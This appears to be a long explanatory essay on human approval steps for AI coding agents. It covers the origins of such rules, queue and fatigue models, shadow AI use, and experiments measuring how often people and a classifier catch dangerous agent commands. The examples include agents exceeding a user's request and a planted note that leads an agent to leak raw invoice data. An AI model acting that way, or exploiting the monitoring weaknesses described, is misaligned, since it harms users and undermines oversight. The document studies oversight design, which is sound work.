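Organizations do learn from failure, and managers can add an approval because of what they learned. The management magazine strategy+business describes a study of more than 4,600 rocket launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, of which 426 failed. Organizations that had suffered failures were less likely to fail later than those with none on record. Liu and Triantis, who attribute this research to Madsen and Desai (2010), add that knowledge gained from failure also decayed more slowly than knowledge from success.

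The launch data show that organizations learn from failure, but not that they learn through approval rules. A team whose rocket explodes can redesign a valve instead of adding an approval step. Outcomes can also mislead people about what needs fixing. The magazine contrasts NASA's responses to two shuttle flights. Both *Atlantis* in 2002 and *Columbia* in 2003 shed insulating foam at launch, but *Atlantis* came home safely and the agency kept flying. An AI agent that tries to delete a live database and fails only because it lacks the password is a similar near miss, and may prompt no new rule.

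*How can individuals, groups and organizations learn from failure?* (2020), from the Stockholm School of Economics, summarizes a literature review by Kristina Dahlin and colleagues, who distinguish bad processes that happen to succeed from sound processes that happen to fail. When a sound process fails, managers may make the opposite mistake and add a review step to a process that was working well enough. They may also overreact to a machine's involvement, since experiments show that people can lose trust in an algorithm after seeing it err.

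Avoiding blame is another reason for managers to want approvals. In *The Blame Game* (2011), the political scientist Christopher Hood describes how officials protect themselves by managing the story, handing responsibility to somebody else, or choosing procedures that leave them less exposed, such as following a protocol instead of using their own judgment. An approval layer helps with all three. It gives a manager something to announce after an outage, and it means that a tired engineer who approves the next bad change shares responsibility for it.

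Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, make a related argument about workplace safety. They separate safety work, meaning activities whose main purpose is to manage safety, from the safety of work, meaning the prevention of injury. They see safety work as primarily a performance. It may prevent injuries, but that is only one reason people do it. A company may also want to avoid blame, reassure its customers, or show its staff that it cares.

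It is hard to tell from outside why a firm adopted a rule, because a manager who has learned a lesson and a manager who fears for their job may write the same one. Their later behavior should differ, though. A manager who wants fewer deletions should be happy with an access limit that no one ever sees, and should want to know what share of errors the reviewers catch. One who mainly wants protection from blame has little use for either, and could even be embarrassed by the reviewers' measured results.

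Laws and audits are another source of approvals. For AI, the most often cited example is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. INNOQ's *Article 14* reproduces the requirement that developers design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse a system's output, and to halt the system with a "stop" button or something similar, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. Developers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine suggests.

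None of this creates a general duty to approve each action in advance. Depending on the risks, a person who watches a system and can stop it may satisfy the article. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law can waive this for some police, migration, border and asylum uses. *EU AI Act human oversight* points out that this is the only place where the Act sets a number of people, and that "separately" rules out one person confirming while another countersigns. A two-reviewer rule would not meet this requirement if the second engineer only glanced at the first one's approval.

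Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on August 2, 2026, but European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. According to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), that amendment took effect on July 27, six days before the old deadline. The timeline in European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its author updated in October 2026, gives the new dates:

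- December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit.
- August 2, 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that the delay covers the requirements on high-risk systems as a group, including human oversight. The requirements were delayed partly because the bodies writing the technical standards had missed their deadlines. A company that added an approval step to its coding agent in 2026 and cited Article 14 was therefore preparing early at best. Ordinary coding agents probably fall outside the high-risk categories.

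Firms may still write more rules than a law requires. *Do Rules Breed Rules?* (2016) used archives and interviews at Gasunie, a Dutch gas network company, to study how outside rules lead to further rules inside an organization, with red tape as a by-product. Uncertainty about what a law requires is one likely reason. A compliance officer who isn't sure what "effective" oversight means can stay safe by requiring a signature for everything, even though this tires other people. This is consistent with Schulz's finding, which concerns the effect of a university's own accumulated rules. Even if a firm's own rules reduce the need for more of them, new laws can keep the rulebook growing.

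### Three ways to sort rules

The public administration scholar Barry Bozeman defines red tape as rules that people still have to follow, and that burden them, but that don't serve their intended purpose. Some rules are red tape from the start, and others become red tape later. Suppose a firm requires a person to approve every deletion its agents propose, and a year later removes the agents' permission to delete live data. If the rule still covers deletions of temporary files that anyone can recreate, it has become red tape. The same rule was useful while the agents could still delete the bookings table, even if people found it burdensome and complained, so we can't identify red tape from complaints alone.

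In a 1996 article on two types of bureaucracy, Paul Adler and Bryan Borys distinguished enabling procedures from coercive ones. Enabling procedures help people do their work. They record what colleagues have learned, include the reasons for them, and can be repaired by the people who use them when they fail. Managers use coercive procedures to force compliance from people they don't trust. Adler had studied a California car plant run by Toyota and General Motors, where assembly workers wrote and revised their own detailed work procedures, even though few jobs are more tightly regulated.

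An enabling review of an agent's script might show the engineer which tables it will touch, how many records it will change and how to undo the changes. A coercive review might show a line of code and a box to tick. Both might take two minutes, but if Adler and Borys are right, the engineer will resent the second far more, so the time spent on approvals would poorly predict who tries to get around them. Osadchiy's review reports no significant negative effect of formal rules on innovation across studies, contrary to a long tradition of claims that bureaucracy inhibits new ideas. This offers some support for the view that formal rules needn't stifle people. The average effect could be near zero because good and bad procedures cancel out, or because rules have little effect either way.

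In his 1954 study of an American gypsum mine and factory, Alvin Gouldner examined who supported the rules. Managers and workers both ignored the factory's no-smoking rule except when inspectors visited, a pattern Gouldner called mock bureaucracy. Both groups supported the safety rules and helped shape them, which he called representative bureaucracy. Rules that one side imposed on the other, such as penalties for absence, caused the most conflict.

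A permission prompt that everyone clicks through with the manager's knowledge resembles the no-smoking rule. It causes little conflict and probably no shadow agents, because people can follow it without paying attention. It also leaves a long log of approvals that an auditor could mistake for evidence of scrutiny. Two-person review of changes to critical code may be the other kind of rule, since many engineers would want it even if no manager required it. Gouldner's distinction matters particularly for the third link, because it suggests that rules are most likely to drive people elsewhere when managers both impose and enforce them. A survey that measures only how many approvals a firm has would miss this.

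### Safety clutter, and why it stays

In 2018 Drew Rae and colleagues gave the name "safety clutter" to procedures, documents, roles and activities that exist in the name of safety but don't make operational work safer. One kind is duplication. If two activities do the same job, Rae says on the podcast The Safety of Work, at least one is unnecessary. Another is generalization, in which managers apply a requirement that made sense for one task to many others. For example, a firm might require a security review for agents that touch payment data, then extend it to an agent that formats meeting notes.

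AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026) reports that construction companies added safety requirements easily, especially after incidents or outside pressure, and found them difficult to remove. Corrective actions after serious events often became blanket requirements that applied far beyond the original hazard. "We have this safety policy that is generic and outdated," one safety coordinator said. Of all the research here, this most closely matches the first link because it directly connects incidents to new rules. But it covers corrective actions in general, and a corrective action, such as a blanket requirement to wear gloves, need not involve approval.

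The clutter persists because removing a rule takes more justification than adding one. myosh's *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it*, a software vendor's summary of the research, reports that in every organization in the study, "evidence is not demanded for adding activities". Someone who wants to remove an activity has to argue that nothing bad will happen without it, and may get the blame if something does. The engineers who would save ten minutes a day are unlikely to stay grateful for long. Keeping an approval can therefore be in a manager's own interest, even if they think it is probably useless.

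Simplifying rules can also backfire. The researchers warn that deliberate attempts to simplify safety are likely to produce more generalization, and this could happen with agents. A firm with three separate approval rules, for deployments, database changes and payments, might replace them with one rule that a person must approve every agent action. It would then have fewer rules, but more actions would need approval.

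But many tiresome rules record real lessons. Organization theorists have long described rules as a form of memory, which keeps what people learned even after those people have left. A new engineer who finds the two-person review pointless may never have seen a single mistyped command take down a checkout page. A year without disasters doesn't prove that a rule is useless, because the firm would see none whether reviewers had stopped two or there were none to stop.

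This is a strong argument against deleting rules just because they are old or unpopular. It is a weaker defense of any particular approval, because a year without disasters can't show that the approval works either. A firm can also keep the lesson while changing the rule, for example by replacing a second signature with an access limit. If the firm records which failure prompted a rule, people who later consider removing it will at least know what it was meant to prevent.

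## Formal models: when another approval makes things worse

A firm that remembers why it added an approval still has to work out whether the approval helps. The four mathematical models below cover mistakes that get past several reviewers, time spent in a queue, reviewers who tire, and employees who decide whether to comply. Numbers without a named source are illustrative.

### Reviewers in series

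In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Sah and Stiglitz showed that how an organization arranges its decision-makers affects which mistakes it makes. They compared hierarchies, in which a project goes ahead only if every evaluator approves it, with polyarchies, in which one approval is enough.

An approval chain is a hierarchy. Suppose a database engineer reviews every script that an agent writes for the live bookings database, and approves 95% of the good scripts and 20% of the bad ones. After an outage, the firm requires an equally accurate security engineer to approve each script as well. If their mistakes are independent, 90.25% of good scripts (0.95 × 0.95) and 4% of bad ones (0.20 × 0.20) pass both reviews.

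Cutting the number of bad scripts by four-fifths means having someone read every script, and most scripts are good. Suppose that 20 in every 1,000 scripts are bad, that reading one takes ten minutes, and that wrongly rejecting a good one wastes an hour. The last column below shows how many hours of work a bad script must waste before each added reviewer is worth having.

| Reviewer | Scripts read | Bad scripts stopped | Good scripts rejected | Break-even cost of a bad script |
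|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 16 | 49 | 13 hours |
| Second | 935 | 3.2 | 47 | 63 hours |
| Third | 885 | 0.64 | 44 | 300 hours |

Each added reviewer reads almost as much as the one before but finds a fifth as many bad scripts. A third reviewer is worth adding if a bad script could wipe out every booking, but not if it could only misalign a column in a report. Sah and Stiglitz (1988) studied the general problem in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, weighing the gains from more evaluation against its cost to find the best number of evaluators.

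This result depends heavily on the assumption that the two engineers err independently. Suppose the security engineer trusts the database engineer and approves without reading three times in four. The security engineer then passes a bad script with probability 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.80, and 0.20 × 0.80 = 16% of bad scripts get through. That is only slightly better than the 20% that would get through with the database engineer's approval alone, even though the log shows two approvals for every script.

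Two people who both read carefully can still miss the same thing, for instance if they learned the system from the same outdated wiki. Safety analysts have a standard method for estimating this effect, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which sorts pairs of actions into five levels of dependence and gives a formula for each. For the two engineers, the formulas predict that 4% of bad scripts get through at zero dependence, 4.8% at low, 6.3% at moderate, 12% at high and 20% at complete dependence. These are rough guides, which Yang and Park set out to improve in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*. The same problem arises when a firm has one AI system check another. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) warn in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that shared blind spots would then produce false confidence.

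Adding a second reviewer, even a useless one, doesn't let more bad scripts through unless the database engineer becomes less careful. If each engineer relies on the other and passes 45% of bad scripts, 0.45 × 0.45 = 20.25% get through, slightly more than the 20% that one careful engineer passes alone. The second approval lets more bad scripts through when each engineer passes more than the square root of 0.20, or about 44.7%, of them.

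*Washed Out by the Crowd?* (Ye, 2026) gives a reason why people might relax that much, using a model in which later reviewers can correct an analyst's report. For example, if a careful developer submits a correct script 90% of the time and a careless one 70% of the time, their results differ by 20 percentage points without review. If reviewers leave 95% of correct scripts correct and repair 80% of faulty ones, the careful developer's scripts end up correct 93.5% of the time and the careless developer's 90.5%, a difference of only 3 points. A manager who looks only at what reaches the live system can hardly tell the two developers apart, so careful work earns little reward.

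Ye instead proposes comparing the final version with the one the author first submitted. In this example, the reviewers leave the careful developer's script unchanged 87.5% of the time and the careless developer's 72.5%, a gap of 15 points. This works only if the reviewers really review. If they approve everything, every script comes back unchanged and the comparison can't distinguish the two developers.

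A hierarchy can also become a polyarchy unintentionally, through an informal habit that wouldn't appear in a policy document. If one engineer rejects a script and the developer can take it to the other, either engineer's approval is enough, and 36% of bad scripts pass, which is more than with a single reviewer.

### Waiting for a reviewer

The simplest queue model assumes that requests arrive at random, that a single reviewer handles them one at a time, and that review times vary randomly around an average. If λ requests arrive per hour and the reviewer can handle μ, the average time from request to decision is

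T = 1/(μ − λ)

If a reviewer can handle 10 requests an hour, a request takes 30 minutes to clear on average when 8 arrive an hour, 2 hours when 9.5 arrive, and 10 hours when 9.9 arrive. Going from 8 to 9.5 raises the workload by less than a fifth but quadruples the time to clear. At 8 requests an hour, the reviewer is idle for a fifth of the day, and that slack keeps the queue short, though a manager might mistake it for waste.

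Now suppose the firm requires two approvals per change instead of one and hires nobody. A small team shares the reviewing, and a different person does the second review, since a repeat by the same person would be pointless. Developers submit 4.75 changes an hour. With one review each, the average change clears in about 11 minutes. With two reviews, one after the other, the team receives 9.5 requests an hour. Each request takes an average of 2 hours, including the wait, so a change takes 4 hours. At 4 changes an hour, the second review would raise the average from 10 minutes to an hour. At 5, requests would arrive as fast as the team could handle them, and the queue would never settle.

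Real queues differ from this one. Changes tend to bunch before a release, which makes waits longer. Reviewers also speed up when they see a backlog, which makes waits shorter but may make their reviews less thorough.

Delays depend on how much review times vary as well as on their average, because one very long job holds up everything behind it. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply this to work that a person either does by hand or checks after an AI system drafts it. In one of their examples, a manual task takes an hour on average. Checking an AI draft takes half an hour, but 15% of drafts contain an error that escapes the check and comes back as extra work, which brings the average to 51 minutes. That is still faster than working by hand, but the times vary much more.

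If one task arrives every two hours, their formula puts the average wait before anyone starts on it at 33 minutes for manual work and 42 minutes with AI. Above about 0.76 tasks an hour, the wait is shorter with AI, because a team close to overload gains more from the time saved than it loses from the unpredictability. The model is therefore not an argument against using agents, but it does show that a firm can't judge an agent by how quickly reviewers clear its work, particularly if the errors they miss go to another team and aren't counted in the figures.

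A long wait can also make an approval useless. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing agents, compares the expected wait with the period in which someone can still reverse the action. If an agent deletes files and the storage system keeps deleted files for an hour, a reviewer who looks after two hours can only record what happened. The framework's options are to add reviewers, refer fewer actions to them, prohibit that kind of action, or automatically deny any request that nobody can review in time. Automatic denial is the safe choice, but it looks much like a ban to the person waiting.

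Adding reviewers may not be enough if agents keep producing more. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) shows that if an institution caps its total review time while demand for review grows, it has to admit a shrinking share of the work to keep the backlog bounded. Suppose the cap is 100 hours a week, and the work arriving each week needs 100 hours of review this year, 200 next year and 400 the year after. The admitted share then falls from 100% to 50% to 25%. The institution can ration admission openly, or it can leave people waiting in the queue until some give up.

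One way to ration reviewers' attention is to assign a cost to using it. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) gives each task sent to a person a fixed cost, plus a delay cost that rises at an increasing rate as the queue lengthens. A referral that is worthwhile when the queue is short may therefore not be worthwhile when it is long. Most approval rules require the same sign-off however long the queue is.

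### The tiring reviewer

The queue formula treats the reviewer's hundredth decision of the day as no worse than the first. Emre Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity*, from June 2026, drops that assumption. Turan sets the reviewer's reliability, meaning the chance of catching a dangerous action, at

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where ℓ is the number of requests the reviewer has handled and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything dangerous in the first 25 requests. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each request, reaching 60% at the 45th. From the 65th onward the reviewer catches only one dangerous action in five.

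Turan tested this on a list of 125 actions that a coding agent might take, many of them deliberately hard to judge. An automated guard gave each action a risk score, using fixed rules for clear cases and a language model for the rest. Actions above a threshold went to the simulated reviewer, and the others went ahead without review. A dangerous action could get through if the guard scored it too low or if the tired reviewer approved it. Lowering the threshold reduced the guard's misses but sent more actions to the reviewer.

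| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions that pass at that share | Dangerous actions that pass if all are escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When the reviewer's capacity is 25, sending every action for review lets through 57% of the dangerous ones, compared with 42% when the guard sends only 64% of actions. Doubling the reviewer's capacity helps more than choosing the best threshold.

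Turan assumed the fatigue and studied no people, so the result illustrates the assumption but doesn't support it. Turan also chose which actions to label dangerous. When three AI personas with different attitudes to risk labeled the same actions, they agreed only moderately, and one called 87 safe while another called 45 safe. The "dangerous" category is also broad. Turan thought 52 of its 83 actions should require a person's approval rather than be banned outright, so letting one through wouldn't always do harm.

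The formula also leaves out recovery. If the reviewer starts fresh each morning, spreading the 125 requests over five days keeps the load at 25 a day, and the simulated reviewer catches everything. Five reviewers sharing the requests on one day would do just as well. The advice to escalate less therefore applies to firms that can't or won't add reviewers.

The guard also has to be reasonably good at sorting. If dangerous actions are spread evenly through the queue, the formula implies that a reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches about 48% of the dangerous actions among all 125 requests, or about 65% of those among 80 requests. Sending only 80 is better if those 80 contain at least three-quarters of the dangerous actions. A guard that picked 80 at random would include only 64% of them, so the firm would do better to send all 125.

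### Reviewers who check less on purpose

Fatigue isn't the only reason to skim. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, the reviewer never tires, but every minute spent on one draft delays all the others. A sensible reviewer therefore reads a draft only if the chance that it contains an error exceeds

π* = θ/(κK)

where θ is the cost of tying up reviewer time, κ is how quickly checking finds errors, and K is the loss from an error that escapes. As the queue grows, θ rises and the reviewer lets more drafts through unread. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, risky drafts become more common. The extra checking lengthens the queue, and the threshold for reading a draft rises from about an 11% chance of error to about 33%. The reviewer becomes less thorough just as the work gets riskier.

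When scrutiny falls during the day, the cause may be congestion or fatigue. Scrutiny should recover from congestion as soon as the backlog clears, even late in the afternoon, but clearing the backlog won't help tired reviewers until they have rested. Telling reviewers to try harder is unlikely to do much in either case.

Reviewers may also check less because they think the agent rarely makes mistakes. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculates how long someone should spend checking a draft if a defect takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair, and ten hours to sort out if the reviewer misses it. Checking stops being worthwhile once fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are defective. If 10% are defective, the best checking time is about 12 minutes, and if 1% are, it is less than a minute. In both cases, about 0.85% of drafts still go out with a defect. A better agent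 therefore saves time, but it doesn't reduce the share of drafts that go out with a defect until its own defect rate falls below 0.85%.

That result holds only if the reviewer knows the agent's true error rate. A reviewer who believes it is 1% when it is really 10% saves about 12 minutes a draft but lets through ten times as many defects. The firm loses about 34 minutes a draft once the time other people spend on those defects is included. Lijo tested something similar on an AI reviewer that checked figures against company filings. When told the drafts contained a tenth of their actual errors, the AI checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and 22.5% of briefs went out with a wrong figure instead of none. Human reviewers may behave differently.

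Lijo also gives a standard for removing an approval. To be 95% confident that the defect rate is below 0.85%, a firm would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no defects. Few managers could produce that record when they drop a review step, or show that the defect rate is above 0.85% when they keep one.

### The choice to comply

The discussion so far has assumed that everyone goes through the approval process, however slow or sloppy it is. In *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) examined why people sometimes don't. They interviewed 17 employees of two large companies and found that the decision to follow a security policy depended on the costs and benefits people had experienced and those they expected. Beautement and colleagues argue that people comply up to a point, after which compliance wanes. *Comply or die is dead*, a later analysis of interviews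 with 126 employees, also found that some felt security conflicted with getting their work done.

The word "budget" implies that separate demands add up. According to *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a set of slides on this research, the load accumulates over tasks, and the perceived burden matters more than the measured one. Imagine a developer who will put up with 30 minutes of security chores a day. Passwords, remote logins and training already take 20, and each agent approval feels like 2 minutes. The developer will accept five approvals, but at the sixth will start to neglect something. That might be the approval, but it might equally be the password rule, in which case the agent's logs would show no problem. The firm could make room for five more approvals by removing 10 minutes of unrelated chores.

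This arithmetic is much more precise than the evidence. Seventeen interviews are enough to suggest that tolerance runs out, but not to show at what point or whether it happens all at once.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) explain in *Delegation and Verification under AI* why a breaking point might be sudden. In their model, a worker decides how much to delegate to an AI system and how carefully to check its output, and has less at stake than the institution does. In their illustrative figures, success is worth 14 units more than failure to the worker and 26 units more to the institution. The worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. A worker who is too poor at spotting AI errors for checking to be worthwhile still gains by delegating a task that would take 3 units of effort by hand. The worker's expected results fall by 1.4 units, but the effort saved is worth 3, a net gain of 1.6. The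 institution loses 1.7, because its expected results fall by 2.6 and it benefits from only 30% of the effort saved, or 0.9.

The worker in this model delegates either everything or nothing. The worker would do the whole task by hand if it took 1.3 units of effort, and delegate all of it if it took 1.5. Friction in using approved tools could have a similar effect. It could rise for months with no visible reaction, until a small further increase led many workers to switch to unapproved tools at once. In a real firm, people would switch at different levels of friction, so the change would be more gradual.

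The amount of movement that a firm can afford is easy to derive. Let h₀ be the number of harmful incidents per thousand tasks before the new approval, h₁ the number with it, and hᵤ the number when people use unapproved agents instead. If a share m of the work moves out of sight, the firm's total is

(1 − m)h₁ + m·hᵤ

The new approval does net harm when this exceeds h₀, which happens when

m > (h₀ − h₁)/(hᵤ − h₁)

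Suppose an approval requirement cuts harm from 10 incidents per thousand tasks to 6, while unapproved use causes 20 per thousand. The break-even share is (10 − 6)/(20 − 6), so the requirement increases total harm if it pushes more than 28.6% of the work into unapproved use. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured all three for a real firm.

The break-even share is very sensitive to these numbers. If unapproved use caused 50 incidents, the share would fall to 9.1%. It would also be 9.1% if unapproved use caused 20 incidents but the approval cut harm only from 10 to 9, so a little avoidance is enough to cancel the benefit of a weak approval. If unapproved use caused 12, the share would be two-thirds. If it caused fewer than 10, the firm would not be worse off than before the approval, however much work moved.

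The formula counts only the work that shifts to unapproved agents because of the new approval. If unapproved agents already handled 20% of a firm's work, the approval would do net harm only if a further 22.9% of the total shifted to them. A survey that finds 35% unapproved use therefore can't show that an approval backfired, because most of that use may have begun before the rule.

On the other hand, the break-even share ignores the time approvals take, so an approval can become a very poor use of time well before it makes the firm less safe. Say each approval takes five minutes. If no work moves, a thousand approvals take about 83 hours and prevent four incidents, or 21 hours per incident. If a quarter of the work moves, the remaining approvals take 62.5 hours, and the firm as a whole has only half an incident fewer per thousand tasks, or 125 hours for each incident prevented.

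The formula also assumes that the work employees move to an unapproved agent is typical. They might move only trivial jobs, or they might move the urgent and risky ones that reviewers were slowest to clear. And it counts every incident equally, though losing the bookings database is much worse than losing a draft memo.

### When people leave the queue

The queue model and the break-even formula can be combined if using an unapproved agent avoids the approval, but often it wouldn't. A developer who secretly uses an agent to write a script still needs the database engineer to approve the script. So suppose instead that the queue is for permission to use an agent on a piece of work, that reviewers can handle 10 requests an hour, and that employees use an unapproved agent whenever a decision would take more than an hour.

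If employees make 9.5 requests an hour and all of them join the queue, the wait is 2 hours. Each request that goes elsewhere shortens the wait for the rest, so once half a request an hour goes elsewhere, the wait is down to an hour and nobody else has a reason to leave. Only about 5% of the work has moved, far below the 28.6% threshold.

If agents become so useful that employees have 14 requests an hour, the same process settles with 9 an hour going through the queue and 5, or 36%, going elsewhere. On the earlier figures, the approval does net harm once employees have more than 12.6 requests an hour. In both cases the manager of the queue sees 9 requests an hour and a one-hour wait, and can't tell from this whether the firm has enough reviewers or a third of the work is going elsewhere.

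Bartolucci and Vivo note that people inside a firm may route work around a slow tool, but they leave this behavior for a later model. The interviews in *From Frontier to Shadow AI* offer some support for it, but the size of the effect is unknown.

*Governing Bring Your Own AI* (Bello and Hastings, 2026) presents a model of the risk when employees use personal AI accounts for work. Bello and Hastings find that a ban on its own leaves risk close to where it was without one. They get this result because their score depends on how many of seven kinds of technical control a firm has in place, and they assign none to a firm that relies on a ban. No employee in the model decides whether to obey the ban, so the model can't show that bans drive people to hide their use, though that is plausible. Bello and Hastings say that the model gives the direction of effects, not their measured size.

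Catalini and colleagues make a broader claim: as machines get cheaper and human checking doesn't, using AI without verifying its work becomes rational for the user. Whoever skips the check keeps the time saved, while others bear much of the risk. The same incentive could lead an employee to use an agent secretly or a whole firm to drop its reviews. Their argument concerns the economy over years, though, and better automated checks or legal liability could weaken that incentive.

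### What a firm would have to measure

The models need a fairly short list of numbers:

| Quantity | Why it matters | One way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of bad changes that each reviewer passes | Sets the value of a first reviewer | Plant known errors among real requests |
| How often two reviewers miss the same error | Sets the value of a second reviewer | Send the same planted errors to both, separately |
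| Share of good changes that reviewers reject | A cost that grows with each approval | Have someone else re-examine a sample of rejections |
| Requests per hour and reviewing capacity | Determine the wait | Time stamps on requests and decisions |
| Rework after approval | Shows whether fast reviews save time | Follow each change for several months |
| Catch rate by workload and by length of queue | Separates fatigue from congestion | Plant errors at busy and quiet times, early and late in a shift |
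| Share of work that moves because of the approval | One side of the break-even test | Compare teams that get the new rule with similar teams that don't |
| Harm per thousand tasks: before the approval, with it, and with unapproved agents | Sets the break-even share | Incident records, plus an estimate of unapproved tasks that went well |

Firms could collect most of these from their own systems, and several are on Reid and colleagues' list of measurements. Rework takes longer to measure because the rare, expensive failures that matter most may not appear for months.

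The last two rows are much harder to fill in. Surveys can estimate how much unapproved use there is, but the break-even test requires knowing how much of that use a particular approval caused. It also requires a rate of harm for work that employees are hiding, and they have the most reason to hide it when something has gone wrong.

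## Controlled experiments on people who review and approve

An error planted among real requests at a working company could do damage if a reviewer missed it. Experimenters can instead build an imitation workplace where nothing harmful can run.

### One dangerous command in a routine session

Anthropic published a large experiment of this kind in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code. It paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to take part in a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

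The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. The classifier that reviews commands in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

Adding a human check after the classifier would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers refused just 6 of the 116 commands that got past the classifier. If the two made mistakes independently, the testers should have refused about 16. These numbers are small, but they suggest that people and the classifier tend to miss the same commands. Even so, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

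Testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If they had stayed as careful as they were at the start, they would have caught about 17% overall instead of 13.6%. The decline during the session therefore accounts for only 3 or 4 of the 86 percentage points of misses, and some of it may not be fatigue. Anthropic doesn't report whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point in the session. People who click quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner than people who read, so they may be overrepresented in the later results.

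The result partly supports the falling curve in Turan's simulation of a tiring reviewer, but not the assumption that a fresh reviewer catches everything.

The 13.6% calls for caution because Anthropic makes the tool and was arguing for a change to it. The testers were also working on code that wasn't theirs, with no real database at risk. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes how a lack of real risk can distort experiments on browser warnings. In one laboratory study, more than 40% of participants said the setting had encouraged them to click through, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. In another, 53% of all participants ignored a warning on a bank's website, compared with 36% of those using their own passwords. Developers guarding their own company's data would probably refuse more than 13.6% of dangerous commands, but this experiment can't show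 how many more.

It also isn't clear how many of the testers were programmers. The announcement's main text calls them testers, but a chart caption from Anthropic calls them "paid developers". Someone who rarely uses a command line might read a dangerous command carefully and still approve it.

The classifier's 89% catch rate is hard to interpret because Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands it blocked in this experiment, and a check that blocks everything would catch every dangerous command. Anthropic had earlier reported that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of safe actions in real use and missed 17% of dangerous ones. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation, found a significantly higher miss rate on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, partly because the classifier didn't monitor file edits. Both results can be right, since ambiguous tasks are harder to judge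 than clearly dangerous commands. The classifier appears much better than an inattentive person at stopping clearly dangerous commands, but less reliable when the user's instructions are ambiguous.

### When people expect trouble

People do much better when they know that some requests will be dangerous. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on a timed browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands. Across 409,000 decisions, the average player missed a third of the threats. Players missed only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes an entire disk.

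The game makes ignorance a less likely explanation for Anthropic's result, though it wasn't a formal study and its players chose to play. If most players can recognize an obviously destructive command, most of Anthropic's testers probably could have too, had they read it.

People can miss threats even when they are looking for them. The most-missed command in the game ran a script with the harmless name "analyze", and 64.7% of players approved it, although the agent's history just above the prompt showed that the script sent data to an outside server. Players also blocked many safe commands, such as a routine command to delete old build files, which they refused 45% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

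A better approval prompt can help reviewers catch harmful requests that look ordinary. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted note leads the agent to copy raw invoice data into the report, and the agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. Nothing in the request looks wrong, because the recipient is right and the file name is ordinary.

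Hossain and colleagues divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the prompt. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
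| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging that information around the consequence may have helped further, but with 20 people per version, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance.

People took about 17 seconds longer per request with the last version than with the plainest prompt, and they rejected about 6 more safe requests in every hundred. If one request in a thousand is unsafe, and we treat the median times as averages, the last version would stop one more unsafe request in about every 3,200 requests. Reviewing those 3,200 requests would take about 15 more hours, and people would wrongly reject about 190 more of them. That tradeoff is worthwhile if the unsafe request would have leaked the customer database, but not if it would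 have overwritten a draft.

People don't automatically pay more attention to each prompt when they get fewer of them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action stopped 59.6% of these seven. For another group, a model approved eight actions itself and referred the other ten, including all seven unwanted ones. This group stopped only 53.9% of the unwanted actions, even though it had fewer prompts and most of them deserved a refusal.

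Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so this result doesn't refute the fatigue model. But it casts some doubt on the idea that a firm can restore scrutiny just by asking for approval less often.

A third group wrote its own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions the assistant asked about, and the group stopped only about 40% of unwanted actions overall. Yan added later recruits to this group without randomizing them, but the result was similar among the participants who had been randomly assigned. Choosing "ask" only postpones the decision to a moment when the person is trying to get something done.

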